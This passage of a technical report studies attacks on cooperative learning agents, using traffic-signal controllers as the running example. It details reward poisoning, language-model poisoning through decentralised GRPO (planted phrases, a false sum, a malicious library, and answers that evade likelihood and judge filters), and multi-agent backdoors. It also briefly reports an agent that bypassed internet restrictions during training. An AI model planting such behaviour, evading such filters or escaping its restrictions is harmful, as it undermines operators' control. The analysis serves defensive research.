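The difference is larger for harm that requires two agents. If two adjacent controllers choose the blocking phase in the same step, the traffic between them may be unable to leave. With four adjacent pairs on the road, this coincidence would happen about 2.3 times an hour at 20% exploration and about once a week at 1%.

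False rewards can increase these numbers by making the blocking phase look attractive. Methods that give agents a bonus for unfamiliar situations, such as that of Kim and colleagues, may also be manipulated through a detector that reports unusual readings. Training can also affect systems that its designers never meant to include. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that an agent in an OpenAI training run had reached an outside chatbot, although this case did not involve an attack on a cooperative team.

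If a phase is known to be dangerous, the operator can exclude it from exploration and have a device outside the controller reject it. A single attempt to use the phase then reveals a fault or an attack. This does not work for actions that are harmless alone but cause congestion together, such as two long greens that fill the same stretch of road.

### How much to explore

*Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2021) is the main direct comparison of exploration rates under attack, though it is several years old. It tested a single agent trained to reach goals on a 20 by 20 grid. The attacker reversed the sign of the reward at a goal with a fixed probability. Agents with low exploration rates resisted the attack better than those with high rates, but an agent that did not explore at all lost its policy when the attacker reversed 30%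 of rewards. Agents with low rates recovered only partly. When the attacker reversed more than 40% of rewards, every policy failed.

A short run of reversed rewards can explain the collapse without exploration. With a goal reward of 1 and 30% of rewards reversed, the average reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so reaching the goal is still worthwhile. But at the study's learning rate of 0.125, three reversed rewards in a row lower an estimate of 0.4 to 0.225, then 0.072, then −0.062. The agent now rates reaching the goal below wandering for a reward of 0, and if it never explores, it may not return to the goal and correct its estimate.

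This result only weakly supports low exploration in a team under attack. The attacker could act only when the agent reached a goal, whereas rewards on a road arrive steadily. Xu and colleagues also found that reward reversal was a relatively weak attack, so the ranking of exploration rates might change under targeted penalties.

Low exploration can, in theory, slow an attacker down, because the attacker can't reward an action it wants the learner to adopt until the learner tries it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues give an upper bound on the time their fast attack needs. The bound includes the factor (|A|/ε)^k, where |A| is the number of actions and k is the number of situations in which the attacker wants to change the policy. With five actions and two such situations, this factor is 625 at ε = 0.2 and 250,000 at ε = 0.01. The factor is only part of an upper bound, so actual attacks may be much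 faster.

A lower exploration rate also slows recovery, especially in a team. Suppose controllers 2 and 3 have abandoned a good timing plan that works only if both use it. With two actions each and ε = 0.1, each departs from its current choice in 5% of steps, so both try the old plan together about once in 400 steps, or every 67 minutes. With ε = 0.01, this happens about once in 40,000 steps, or every four and a half days. The pair's recovery time is a hundred times longer at the lower rate, whereas a single learner's would be ten times longer. Operators who choose a low rate should therefore schedule joint trials.

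#### Schedules

An exploration schedule makes the agent explore often at first and less as it learns. Majadas and colleagues lowered the exploration rate, ε, steadily from 1 to 0 over 5,000 episodes, and the attack ran from the beginning. When the attacker reversed fewer than 30% of rewards, the agent learned to reach the goal in only a few more steps than the best route takes. At 30% to 40%, its policy got worse once exploration became rare, and at 50% or more, the agent failed throughout.

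Early exploration gives the agent many results to average, so a few false ones matter less. The agent is most vulnerable at the end of the schedule, because once ε = 0 it cannot correct what it learned from a late attack. Keeping ε slightly above zero would avoid this, but some harmful actions could then pass as exploration. The schedule also needs protection, because an attacker who can reset ε to 1 can disrupt traffic on the road without falsifying any rewards.

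#### Optimism that allows for corruption

An optimistic learner chooses the action with the highest plausible value instead of the highest estimated one. To allow for an attack, it can add C/n to the average result of an action it has tried n times, where C is the most the attack is assumed to change the rewards in total. If C = 30 and the first three results for a main-road green are falsely 0, the plausible value is 0 + 30/3 = 10. The well-tested side street has a value of 7, so the controller keeps trying the main road. After seven more results, all honest and equal to 9.6, the average is 6.72 and the plausible value is 9.72, and the true value has stayed within the allowance throughout.

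But the learner has to choose C in advance. If C is too small, the attacker can exceed it, and if C is too large, the learner keeps testing bad actions. With C = 3,000, the learner could try a worthless action 313 times before the allowance fell below 9.6. On a real road, each of those trials would delay traffic. Honest teammates who explore also change an agent's rewards, and a C that covers both their effects and an attack may be too large to be useful.

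Xu and colleagues note that methods with guarantees against corruption in simple settings do not carry over to deep reinforcement learning. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) instead trains a learner against simulated attackers that falsify its rewards, with a separate attacker for each task. This does not require a fixed allowance in the learner's formula, but the protection depends on how well the simulated attackers represent real ones.

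#### Simulation first

Training in a simulator moves the dangerous trials off the road. The team can explore widely there and then start work on the road with a low exploration rate, which also makes a compromised controller easier to detect. But the simulator needs the same checks as any other source of rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give training on an untrusted simulator as a practical example of reward poisoning. Too little exploration on the road can also leave the team unable to correct for errors in the simulated traffic.

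#### What to use for the road

There is little evidence about teams to guide this choice. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites 16 works in its short overview of poisoning research, and describes only two as multi-agent and one as federated. Liu and Lai describe the existing defences they reviewed as single-agent, and Wu and colleagues knew of no defences for offline teams. The comparisons of exploration rates and schedules come from one study of one agent on a grid. For teams, there are proofs that attacks can work, and there are simulations with two agents, but neither establishes a safe exploration rate.

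Training the five controllers in simulation first is the easiest remedy to justify, because it prevents harm even if there is no attacker. On the road, they could begin at 1% exploration with dangerous phases excluded, and the supervisor could supply the random draws. Each week, adjacent pairs could try alternative timing plans together at a quiet hour while a separate detector measures the queues. If the reported rewards disagree with the detector, the operator should stop the controllers' learning before correcting their policies, because controllers still learning from false rewards would soon undo the correction.

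## Checking for harmful behaviour planted during training

A separate detector can expose false rewards, but an attacker can also plant harmful behaviour without falsifying any reward, by attaching the behaviour to actions that deserve a good reward. Teams that pool their trials are easy targets because each member learns from actions it did not choose. The clearest evidence comes from language models that train together on separate machines.

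### How pooled answers spread a habit

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is a method for training language models by trial and error. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and an automatic checker scores each one, typically 1 if the final answer is correct and in the required format, and 0 otherwise. The method then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

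Training makes every word of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The method uses the group average instead of a critic's value estimate.

In the decentralised version, several computers (nodes) each generate some of the answers and send them to the others. Every node scores the pooled answers and updates its own model. The nodes exchange only text, which takes far less bandwidth than exchanging model parameters.

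Suppose four nodes each contribute three answers to a question, and 6 of the 12 answers are correct. The average score and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct answers get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones get −1. Three of the correct answers come from a dishonest node, which added an unwanted phrase to their working. The checker does not assess the working, so these three also get +1, and half of the answers that training reinforces contain the phrase.

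The comparison even makes the phrase look useful, because answers containing it have an average advantage of +1, while the nine honest answers (three correct and six wrong) average −0.33. Every word of an answer gets the same advantage, so training cannot separate the phrase from the calculation that earned the score.

The effect weakens as the honest models improve. If eight of their nine answers are correct, the advantage of a correct answer falls to 0.30, and if all 12 answers are correct, it is zero. But by then the honest models may have learned the phrase. Once all 12 answers contain it, the positive and negative advantages cancel out, so training neither encourages nor discourages the phrase. Disconnecting the dishonest node then would not stop the honest models from using it.

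Pooling gives the attacker access to training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes centrally run GRPO as essentially robust to poisoned preference data (outside judgements about which answers are better) because the method doesn't use such data. The paper assumes a trusted computing provider and explicitly excludes the decentralised case.

### What the honest models learned

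In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested four attacks on decentralised GRPO. They trained four models together, one of them malicious, on school mathematics or programming problems. Each round used 32 questions with 12 answers each, and each experiment ran for 100 rounds with five random seeds. The table shows how often the honest models' own answers contained the planted behaviour, and whether two defences stopped it.

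| Planted behaviour | Result without a defence | Likelihood check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the working | Almost 100% of answers, after about 40 rounds | Stopped | Stopped |
| The claim that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% | Not stopped | Spread until round 50, then faded |
| Use of a code library that the attacker could own | Over 50% | Stopped | Stopped |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Not stopped | Not stopped |

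The attack success rate for the false sum understates the damage, because some models gave other wrong answers for 2 + 2, and these counted as failed attacks. The honest models became much less accurate on new questions that required this sum. The success rate for the code library was lower partly because the models often solved problems without using any of its operations.

These models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters. The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion, though most took longer to succeed. Withholding the correct answers from the nodes didn't help against the two attacks tested this way, because the attacker could guess each correct answer by generating several answers and taking the most common one.

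How the nodes divide the work also affects whether planted behaviour spreads. When all nodes answered the same questions, the attacker's answers competed with honest ones, and the phrase failed to spread if the attacker supplied only a very small share. When each node chose its own questions and supplied the whole group of answers, the planted answers competed only with the attacker's other answers, and the false sum spread almost as well with a small dishonest share as with a large one. An operator should therefore have several nodes answer each question.

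### Why long answers pass both filters

The likelihood check works only if all nodes hold the same model, because the receiver runs each incoming answer through its own copy and checks that every word was among the 50 most likely at that point. An odd phrase or an unfamiliar library fails this test. But after "2 + 2 =", the word "5" has a small probability that is still high enough to put it in the top 50, so the false sum passes.

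The judge is a separate language model that reads each answer and sets the answer's score to 0 if it finds an error or irrelevant material. Blagoev and colleagues used a version with 14 billion parameters that wrote out its reasoning before deciding. It accepted 3.75% of answers with the planted phrase and 1.54% of those with the false sum. In the example with three planted and three honest correct answers, these rates would cut the phrase's share of the reinforced answers from 50% to about 5%.

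The judge also rejected about a quarter of the honest, high-quality solutions, which leaves the models less to learn from. Without written reasoning, it accepted 95% of the honest solutions but also 86% of those with the phrase. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of the honest solutions and 37% of those with the phrase, so a bigger model is not necessarily a better filter.

The false sum may have spread at first because honest models rarely answer correctly early in training. If the judge misses one planted answer and it is the only success among 12, its advantage is 3.3 instead of 1. Later, the judge also scored honest models 0 when they repeated the false sum, and the repetition became less common.

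Neither filter stops needlessly long answers. The attacker produces them by sampling many answers from the current model and sending the longest correct one. These answers pass the likelihood check because the model itself wrote every word, and they pass the judge because the reasoning is sound. An honest node can also produce a long answer, especially to a hard question. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit for each type of task, which caps the waste but may also cut off some good solutions.

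They also propose making generation exactly reproducible, but did not test this. If all nodes had the same model, ran identical arithmetic and published their random seeds, any node could regenerate an answer and reject the original if the two differed. To stop long answers, someone other than the sender would have to choose the seed. Otherwise the attacker could try many seeds and publish the one that gave the longest answer.

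Some simpler defences failed. A penalty for drifting from the original model gave little protection and slowed honest learning. When the models judged incoming answers themselves, they ended up accepting everything, because training rewarded them for high-scoring answers and never for correct rejections. No test included an attacker who knew about the defence, such as one who wrote answers to mislead the judge.

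These nodes cooperate in learning but not in acting, because each model answers its questions alone and its answers do not change the situation another model faces. Signal controllers that pool their records cooperate in both. They are less vulnerable to this flaw if each action in the records has its own reward, because a useless action then earns no credit from a good one an hour earlier. The flaw returns if a single score covers all 360 steps of an hour.

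### One backdoored member in an acting team

A planted phrase appears all the time, so anyone who reads the answers can find it. A *backdoor* is harder to find because the harmful behaviour appears only after a trigger. Many of the first triggers researchers studied were visible at a glance, such as a small patch in the corner of an image.

A *behavioural trigger* is a sequence of ordinary movements by something the agent can observe, such as an opponent in a game. No single observation is unusual, but a policy with memory can respond to the whole sequence. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) explains that these attacks are hard to detect because defenders would have to recognise subtle patterns over several steps. On the example road, a controller receives one of nine possible detector readings at each step, so there are 9⁵ = 59,049 possible sequences of five readings. If all were equally likely, a given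 sequence would appear about once in 164 hours of testing. In real traffic, some sequences are more common than others, and an attacker would avoid the common ones.

Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) showed in *BLAST* that one backdoored member can make a whole team fail. They started with trained teams, retrained one member to add the backdoor, and left its teammates unchanged. They tested teams of three, five and eight agents in simulated StarCraft battles, using three training algorithms. The table shows the win rates for the team of eight.

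| Algorithm | Clean team | Backdoored team, no trigger | Backdoored team, trigger | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% | 96.7% |
| QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% | 95.1% |
| MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% | 81.1% |

The success rate is the share of the clean team's winning rate that the trigger removes. Across the nine combinations of team and algorithm, it ranged from 81.1% to 100%. Without the trigger, the average reward fell by only 1.5% to 3.8%.

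An earlier version of the attack, tested only on the team of eight, had slightly weaker results (Yu, Yan and Liu, 2024, *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Its success rate was 91.6% with VDN and 90.7% with QMIX. Without the trigger, the team's winning rate fell by 3.7% with VDN and 3.9% with QMIX.

In the games that Fang and colleagues analysed, the backdoored member left the fight but stayed where its teammates could see it. Some teammates moved to bad positions although nobody had altered their policies, the team stopped concentrating its fire, and the enemy defeated the rest. In a second task, where eight agents had to surround ten moving targets, most agents' rewards stayed low for a while after the attack period because the agents were in the wrong places. A test for backdoors should therefore measure the whole team's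 return, and keep measuring after the suspect member behaves normally again.

An ordinary acceptance test could easily miss the small drop in performance when the trigger is absent. An assessor would need about 2,200 games with each version of the team to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95.6% to 93.7% at the usual 5% significance level. Even a detected drop might be a harmless effect of retraining.

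Three existing detectors also did badly. Two of them look for unusual activity inside the policy network, and neither could separate triggered samples from clean ones in the team of eight trained with VDN. The third, BIRD, searches for a change to the input that makes the reward collapse, and it caught two of the nine backdoored policies. Fang and colleagues attribute these failures to the detectors being designed for backdoors that do harm at the moment of the trigger, while this one does harm afterwards.

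All these team results come from simulations. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, using printed triggers. The attacker could change only some of the robot's inputs, as would often be true outside a simulator. This makes backdoors in physical machines a realistic threat, but the test involved only one robot, so it does not show how a real team would react.

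### A backdoor split among several policies

Inspecting each participant's policy separately may not reveal a backdoor. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that splits a backdoor among several malicious participants, each of which shares a policy containing only one fragment. The fragments combine when an honest participant averages the shared policies.

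The paper illustrates this with a maze. An agent trained with an obstacle across the shortest path would learn to take a detour, and a policy with an unexplained detour looks suspicious. The attackers therefore split the obstacle in two. One attacker trains in a maze with the left half and the other in a maze with the right half. Each can still get past, so both policies look almost normal. An honest agent that learns from both avoids the shortest path, although its own maze has no obstacle.

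Suppose the towns that share one signal controller reject any policy that differs from their own in more than 2% of test situations. This check would catch a backdoor that affects 4% of situations but miss four fragments that affect 1% each, and the averaged policy may then misbehave in all 4%. The towns should therefore also test the averaged policy, since that is what runs at their junctions.

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on two Atari video games. The trigger greatly lowered scores, and an undivided backdoor had a similar effect. But they report no test against a detector, so the claim that fragments are harder to find is supported only by argument. The participants shared policies but each played its own game, so the experiment does not cover teams whose members affect one another.

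The theoretical guarantee is weak. The averaged policy differs from the intended backdoored policy by at most 2LB, where L limits how fast action probabilities change with the input and B limits the size of the triggered inputs. The total difference between two sets of action probabilities can never exceed 2, so the bound is informative only if LB is below 1. The paper does not show that this holds for the Atari policies.

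### Checking where each policy came from

Fang and colleagues consider two ways an attacker could plant a backdoor in a team. The attacker could join as a participant and contribute a retrained policy, or work for an outside company that trains policies for the operator. In both cases the operator receives a policy that performs well, so good performance is not evidence that a policy is free of backdoors.

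For each policy, an assessor should record who trained it, which code, simulator and data they used, and who could change it afterwards. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can confirm that the policy at a junction is the one the assessor tested. *Plan2Cleanse* describes a recent attack that needs no access to training and plants a backdoor by editing the parameters of a finished policy. A hash would reveal such an edit, but not a backdoor that a contractor planted before delivery. If controllers keep learning on the road, the operator also needs a log of every update, because each one changes the hash.

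Retraining in a trusted simulator can weaken a backdoor that came with the policy. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on cooperative teams with planted backdoors. With the trigger present, retraining raised the win rate from 21.9% to 82.6% for a team trained with QMIX, and from 35.7% to 82.3% for one trained with COMA. Without the trigger, these teams won 99.1% and 95.1% of their games, so retraining still left noticeable damage. Training from scratch avoids inherited backdoors, as long as the simulator and the pooled records are clean.

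### Checking the likelihood of shared experience

Controllers that pool experience can use the likelihood check only in an adapted form. When a controller has only two actions, every action is among its two most likely, so a test based on rank would accept everything. The receiver should instead add up evidence over many steps, using the likelihood ratio already described for harmful actions that look like exploration. This requires the sender's policy, which is easy to get if all controllers share one network and much harder if each has its own.

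This check covers only the actions. A dishonest sender can still pair likely actions with false observations or rewards. It can also generate many honest records and send only those that support a harmful habit, as in the attack with long answers. Requiring complete, numbered records of every step would reveal this selection.

### Watching for a change in behaviour

BehaviorGuard is an online defence, meaning that it works while the policy is running. It does not try to find the trigger. Yu and colleagues observed that backdoors shift a policy's action probabilities, whatever the trigger looks like, and designed a score for this shift. From clean runs, the defender calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the probability p of each action. The score at each step is

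drift = ½ × sum over actions of ((p − μ) / σ)²

Suppose controller 2 gives the main road green with an average probability of 0.7 and the side street with 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the probabilities are now 0.75 and 0.25, the drift is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. If they are 0.95 and 0.05, the drift is ½ × (6.25 + 6.25) = 6.25.

The defender sets an alarm level that only 5% of clean steps exceed. One controller would still exceed it on 18 clean steps an hour, so BehaviorGuard intervenes only after five steps in a row above that level. From then on, it has a 50% chance of replacing each action with the most common one at that point in the clean runs. For teams, it combines the members' scores and can correct everyone's actions, because one compromised member can disrupt them all. A separate score for the whole run indicates whether a policy is likely to contain a backdoor.

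In tests on cooperative teams, BehaviorGuard raised the win rate when the trigger was present from 21.9% to 96.9% with QMIX and from 35.7% to 94.2% with COMA, and it hardly affected performance without the trigger. Two other defences did about as well. SHINE reached 98.6% with QMIX and 88.1% with COMA, and BIRD, which can also repair policies, reached 95.1% and 93.6%. But both have to reconstruct the trigger and retrain the policy. In single-agent tests, SHINE took 6.75 hours, BIRD about 1.3 hours and BehaviorGuard 35 minutes, including calibration.

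Yu and colleagues also tested a behavioural trigger similar to the one in BLAST. BehaviorGuard restored about 95% of the lost performance, compared with 84% for SHINE and 82% for BIRD. Three of the researchers had also worked on BLAST, so a test by an independent group would be valuable.

The default settings let some harmful actions through. If a backdoor causes 20 harmful steps in a row and all of them exceed the alarm level, the first four and about half of the other 16 go uncorrected, so roughly 12 harmful actions take effect. A backdoor that behaved normally on every fifth step would never trigger a correction, although the score for the whole run might still expose it. That score's threshold also flags 5% of clean runs, so hourly checks on a clean team would raise a false alarm about once every 20 hours.

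The biggest practical difficulty is the need for clean runs. An operator who has only the suspect policy can record its behaviour when no trigger is present and watch for changes, but this baseline would hide any harmful bias that was there all along. Traffic also changes with the seasons and roadworks, and a team that keeps learning changes its own probabilities. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that such shifts may require recalibration. They have not yet tested attackers who train a backdoor to keep its drift low.

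Another drawback for signal controllers is that the reference action depends on the time step, not on the queues. A corrected controller would therefore partly follow a fixed timetable, which is safe but inefficient in unusual traffic. A compromised controller could also report false probabilities that look normal, so the operator should run the monitor on a separate device that calculates them from a verified copy of the policy. An attacker may still be able to falsify the detector readings that this device relies on.

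## Checking what each agent cannot see

False detector readings can mislead a team even if every policy is genuine, because no controller can check what lies outside its own view. Controller 3 can learn about a column of vehicles from junction 2 in three ways. Its own detector counts the vehicles once they arrive, controller 2 may send a message when it releases them, and training has taught controller 3 what controller 2 usually does. An attacker can falsify the reading or the message, and a compromised controller 2 can act differently from how controller 3 has learned to expect.

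The error then spreads because teammates act on its results. Suppose again that a main-road green at junction 3 clears ten vehicles if a column has arrived and two if it has not, while a side-street green clears seven. The main road is the better choice if the chance of a column is above 62.5%. If a false reading hides a column that has arrived, controller 3 gives the side street a green and clears seven vehicles instead of ten. Controller 4, which has the same payoffs, switches to a main-road green when it expects the column. The column never comes, so controller 4 clears two vehicles instead of seven, although nobody has altered anything at junction 4.

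### A false view in a team of five

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) gave an early demonstration of an attack on a cooperative team, using the video game StarCraft II. Five agents trained together and then fought with each acting on its own partial view. Without an attack, the team won 98.9% of its battles and earned an average reward of 20. When the attacker altered one agent's observations, the average reward fell to 9.4 and the team won no battles.

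An altered observation hurts the team only if it leads to a harmful action, so the attack had two steps. Lin and colleagues first trained a separate policy to find the victim's most damaging actions. They then gradually changed the victim's observation until its own policy chose the action they wanted. The victim typically left its teammates, hid until the enemy had almost beaten them, and then walked towards the enemy. The reward fell by 10.62 points, almost as much as when the attacker controlled the victim's actions directly (10.65).

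However, this team could tolerate few mistakes. Even random actions by the same agent cut the win rate to 3.4%, so a more robust team might suffer less. The changes to the observations were also not especially small. Each observation consisted of 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the attack shifted them by a total of 8.3 on average, equivalent to moving about four of them from one end of the range to the other. The second step also required the victim's network weights.

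### Attackers who know very little

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested attackers who don't know the agents' policies, actions or rewards. In its *Misalign* attack, the attacker can read and alter observations. Teammates who see the same events have related observations, so the attacker trains a neural network to predict each agent's observation from the others'. The attacker then searches for small changes that make these predictions as wrong as possible. In StarCraft, for example, agents often win by all firing at the weakest enemy, and the changes can make a different enemy look weakest to each agent.

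The paper describes the second attacker, *Hadamard*, as having no access. It cannot read anything, but it can still add changes to the observations. Each agent receives a fixed pattern of increases and decreases, and the patterns are perpendicular, so the agents err in unrelated directions. With a permitted change of 2 vehicles, the attacker could add (2, 2) to the two queue counts at junction 2 and (2, −2) at junction 3. These patterns are perpendicular because the products of their matching entries, 4 and −4, add up to zero. The method needs at least as many readings per agent as there are agents, so two counts each are too few to give all five controllers perpendicular patterns.

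The 22 tasks were ten in which agents gather food on a grid, six with warehouse robots and six StarCraft battles. The paper compared its attacks with a white-box attack, random noise, and an imitation attack that copies the victims' policy from 5,000 steps of observations and actions.

- In six of the ten food-gathering tasks, at least one of the new attacks matched or beat imitation.
- In five of the six StarCraft tasks, Misalign beat imitation at many levels of permitted change, and in two it came close to the white-box attack.
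- Hadamard consistently beat random noise in the food-gathering and warehouse tasks, but hardly improved on it in three of the StarCraft tasks.

Observations from as few as 1,000 steps could be enough for Misalign. On the road, that is less than three hours of traffic.

The attacker can also use the prediction errors to choose victims. When the attacker could alter only some agents' observations, Hadamard did more damage if it targeted the easiest agents to predict rather than random ones. The additional loss of return averaged 11.5 percentage points in the food-gathering tasks and about 6 in the other two groups. Attacks can also delay a team without stopping it. The strongest changes lengthened food-gathering episodes by up to 286%, although some weaker ones shortened them by up to 10%.

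Misalign was less effective when agents had narrow views, because their observations were less closely related. The five controllers have no shared view, and only the movement of traffic links their readings, so the attack might be weak on this road. Encrypting the detector links would stop an attacker from reading observations, which would block Misalign but not an attack that alters observations without reading them.

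An attacker who controls an opposing team may also see only part of the contest. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) studied this case in simulated chases, where the attacker's prey tried to escape a team of two or three predators. The attacker trains a separate policy for each number of predators that a prey might see, including zero, so three predators require four policies. Each prey switches between these policies during the chase. Some of these situations are rare, so the policies share training records from similar situations.

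The predators' performance fell to 52% of its normal level when the attacker's view of them failed at random, 56% when it was limited by distance, and 59% when a forest could hide them. The attack worked even when the attacker could not see the predators at all, because the prey learned to flee to the edge of the map. The comparison favours the attack, since the normal level was measured against prey that moved at a fixed speed and changed direction only after collisions. The study also modelled the predators as seeing the whole state, so it shows how an attacker can cope with a partial view, but not how a victim's partial view makes an attack easier. The nearest equivalent on the road would be someone directing a fleet of vehicles through the junctions.

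### Safety limits and teammates that compensate

Some teams learn to raise their reward while keeping a separate measure of danger below a limit. For the traffic controllers, this measure could be the number of vehicles standing on the railway crossing behind junction 4. If a false reading makes controller 4 hold the main road at red, controller 3 may be able to keep the crossing clear by holding traffic back.

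Zhu and colleagues prove that such compensation can exist. If a team is exactly at its safety limit and the honest agents' actions can still affect the cost, then for any small harmful change by the compromised agents, the honest agents have a response that cancels it to a first approximation. The proof does not show that trained agents will find this response. Controller 3, for example, cannot see the queue at junction 4.

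An attacker who takes compensation into account may choose a different attack. Suppose the attacker can make controller 4 hold the main road either before or after a column passes junction 3.

| Timing of the false reading | Vehicles on the crossing without compensation | Vehicles on the crossing with compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the column passes junction 3 | 6 | 1 |
| After the column passes junction 3 | 4 | 4 |

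The second attack leaves more vehicles on the crossing because controller 3 cannot hold any back once the column has passed. The first attack looks worse if controller 3 does nothing, but controller 3 can still hold back five of the six vehicles.

The *MinMax* attack makes this comparison at every step. It chooses the compromised agents' actions a by solving

maximise over a, minimise over v: Q(s, a, u + v)

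Here s is the state, u is the honest agents' normal actions, and v is a limited adjustment to them. In the MinMax-C version, Q is the predicted safety cost. The attacker assumes the honest agents will adjust in the most helpful way, then finds the actions that still do the most harm. The attacker chooses all the compromised agents' actions together, because some violations require two agents. Finally, the attacker looks for false readings, within the permitted size, that make the compromised agents' own policies choose these actions.

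Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on four safety-constrained learning methods. The table shows results for a simulated task in which robot hands turn an object. The attack altered the observations of three of the six agents by up to 0.06 per reading. Each cell gives the reward, then the safety cost.

| Learning method | No attack | Random noise | Earlier attack that maximises cost | MinMax-C |
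|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526, 66 | 497, 129 | 528, 123 | 538, 130 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 619, 0 | 597, 0 | 624, 19 | 627, 21 |
| WCMASAC | 633, 7 | 610, 8 | 630, 21 | 635, 26 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543, 27 | 502, 47 | 547, 42 | 552, 47 |

MinMax-C raised the safety cost in all four cases, and the reward rose slightly too. A safety limit keeps a team from some actions that would earn more, so an attack that makes agents break the limit can increase both the reward and the danger. A monitor that tracks only the reward would not detect the attack. Random noise did about as much harm to two of the teams, but their rewards fell by 29 and 41 points, which a monitor might detect.

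MinMax-C's advantage over the earlier attack is less certain. With MAPPO-Lag, the costs were 21.4 ± 9.6 for MinMax-C and 18.6 ± 9.3 for the earlier attack, so the ranges overlap heavily. In separate tests on a simulated driving task, the attack did the most harm when it assumed a moderate amount of compensation, which supports allowing for compensation.

#### Where the bound comes from

Zhu and colleagues also derive the limit on extra safety cost mentioned earlier. For false readings at a single step, it is

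extra safety cost ≤ 2m²εLB

In this formula, m is the number of compromised agents and ε is the largest permitted change to an observation. L limits how much an agent's action probabilities can shift per unit of change, and B is the most that one agent's action can alter the expected safety cost. The proof multiplies the most that false readings can shift the joint action probabilities of m agents, mLε, by the most that changing those agents' actions can alter the expected cost, mB. The factor of 2 comes from how the proof measures differences between probabilities.

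Suppose a false count of up to 2 vehicles can shift a controller's action probabilities by at most 0.1, and one controller's action can change the expected number of vehicles on the crossing by at most 5. The limit is then 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 1 vehicle with one compromised controller, 4 with two and 9 with three.

The square may overstate the danger of additional compromised agents. If the false readings are introduced at one controller after another, then under the same assumptions each controller adds at most 1 vehicle, whatever the others are doing, so three controllers add at most 3. Harm also grew more slowly than the square in the experiments. With WCMASAC, MinMax-C raised the safety cost by about 6, 12 and 19 points for one, two and three compromised agents. More compromised agents still do more harm, but an assessor should measure the increase instead of assuming that it follows the formula.

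For attacks that last a whole episode, the bound has an extra term proportional to m³ε², because false readings also change which situations the team gets into. In the experiments, however, larger changes did not always do more harm. With two or three compromised agents, the attack was strongest at a permitted change of about 0.06.

All of this assumes a white-box attacker who knows the state, the policies and the critics. Computing the attack took about 0.6 seconds per step on the robot-hand task. That might be too slow for a real robot hand, but it would fit easily into a signal controller's ten-second step. The tests covered only simulated robots and vehicles, so they do not show how large the effect would be on physical equipment.

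### Which message, which recipient and which moment

A false message does harm only if it changes the recipient's action when the choice matters, and more harmful changes are often harder to cause. If controller 3 estimates a 65% chance of a column, a message that lowers the estimate to 60% is enough to switch the green to the side street. But the average loss is only 0.2 vehicles, because the two actions are almost equally good. If the estimate starts at 95%, the message has to lower it by more than 32 percentage points to cause the same switch, and the average loss rises to 2.6 vehicles.

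In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen and colleagues look for messages that have both properties. They define an attack objective, such as making the recipient choose the action it rates worst, and calculate how much a small change in each incoming message would affect that objective. For each agent, the attack selects the messages with the largest effect. It then targets the agent whose selected messages have the largest total effect, and alters them only if that total exceeds a threshold.

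One test used a simulated road network with four junctions and up to 20 cars, each choosing whether to stop or go. The cars shared their full observations, and the attacker altered messages to one car at about half the steps. The table compares ways of choosing which car to attack and when.

| Basis for choosing the victim and moment | Attacked steps where the action changed | Collisions per episode |
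|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.14 |
| Ratio of the best action's value to the worst's | 100% | 0.16 |
| Gap between the two actions' values | 96% | 15.2 |
| Effect of messages on choosing the worst action | 99% | 18.0 |

The ratio-based attack changed every action it targeted but caused almost no extra collisions, probably because it struck mostly when stopping and going were both safe. Using the gap between the values to time attacks works better because the gap is largest when the wrong choice does the most harm. More frequent attacks did not always cause more collisions, since the last method caused only 14.1 when it attacked about three quarters of the steps.

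The choice of message mattered less in this network. When the attacker chose messages at random and left the rest of the method unchanged, the team's reward was slightly lower than with selected messages. On a smaller network with one junction, selecting the messages usually did more harm than choosing them at random. The new methods improved on earlier attacks in half of the study's 30 scenarios.

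The form of the messages made a much larger difference. In a second system, RIAL, the cars learned to communicate with short messages from a small fixed set. None of the tested attacks raised collisions on the large network above 0.67 per episode, compared with 0.16 without an attack. But short messages can leave out useful information. In a navigation task, the team using them earned 0.68 without an attack, while the team sharing full observations earned 1.56.

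If messages come from a fixed set, the recipient can also replace each incoming message with the nearest valid one, a simple check that the study did not test. Each RIAL message consisted of numbers equal to 1 or −1, so valid messages were at least 2 apart, while the attacker could move a message by at most 1. The check would therefore undo any change smaller than 1. It would not help if an attacker replaced one valid message with another, but digital signatures could prevent that substitution.

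These results assume full knowledge of the agents' networks. Some attacks even improved the team's performance, which suggests that those agents had not learned to use their messages well. An assessor should therefore confirm that a team performs well without an attack before treating a small loss under attack as evidence of robustness.

### Relying less on any one channel

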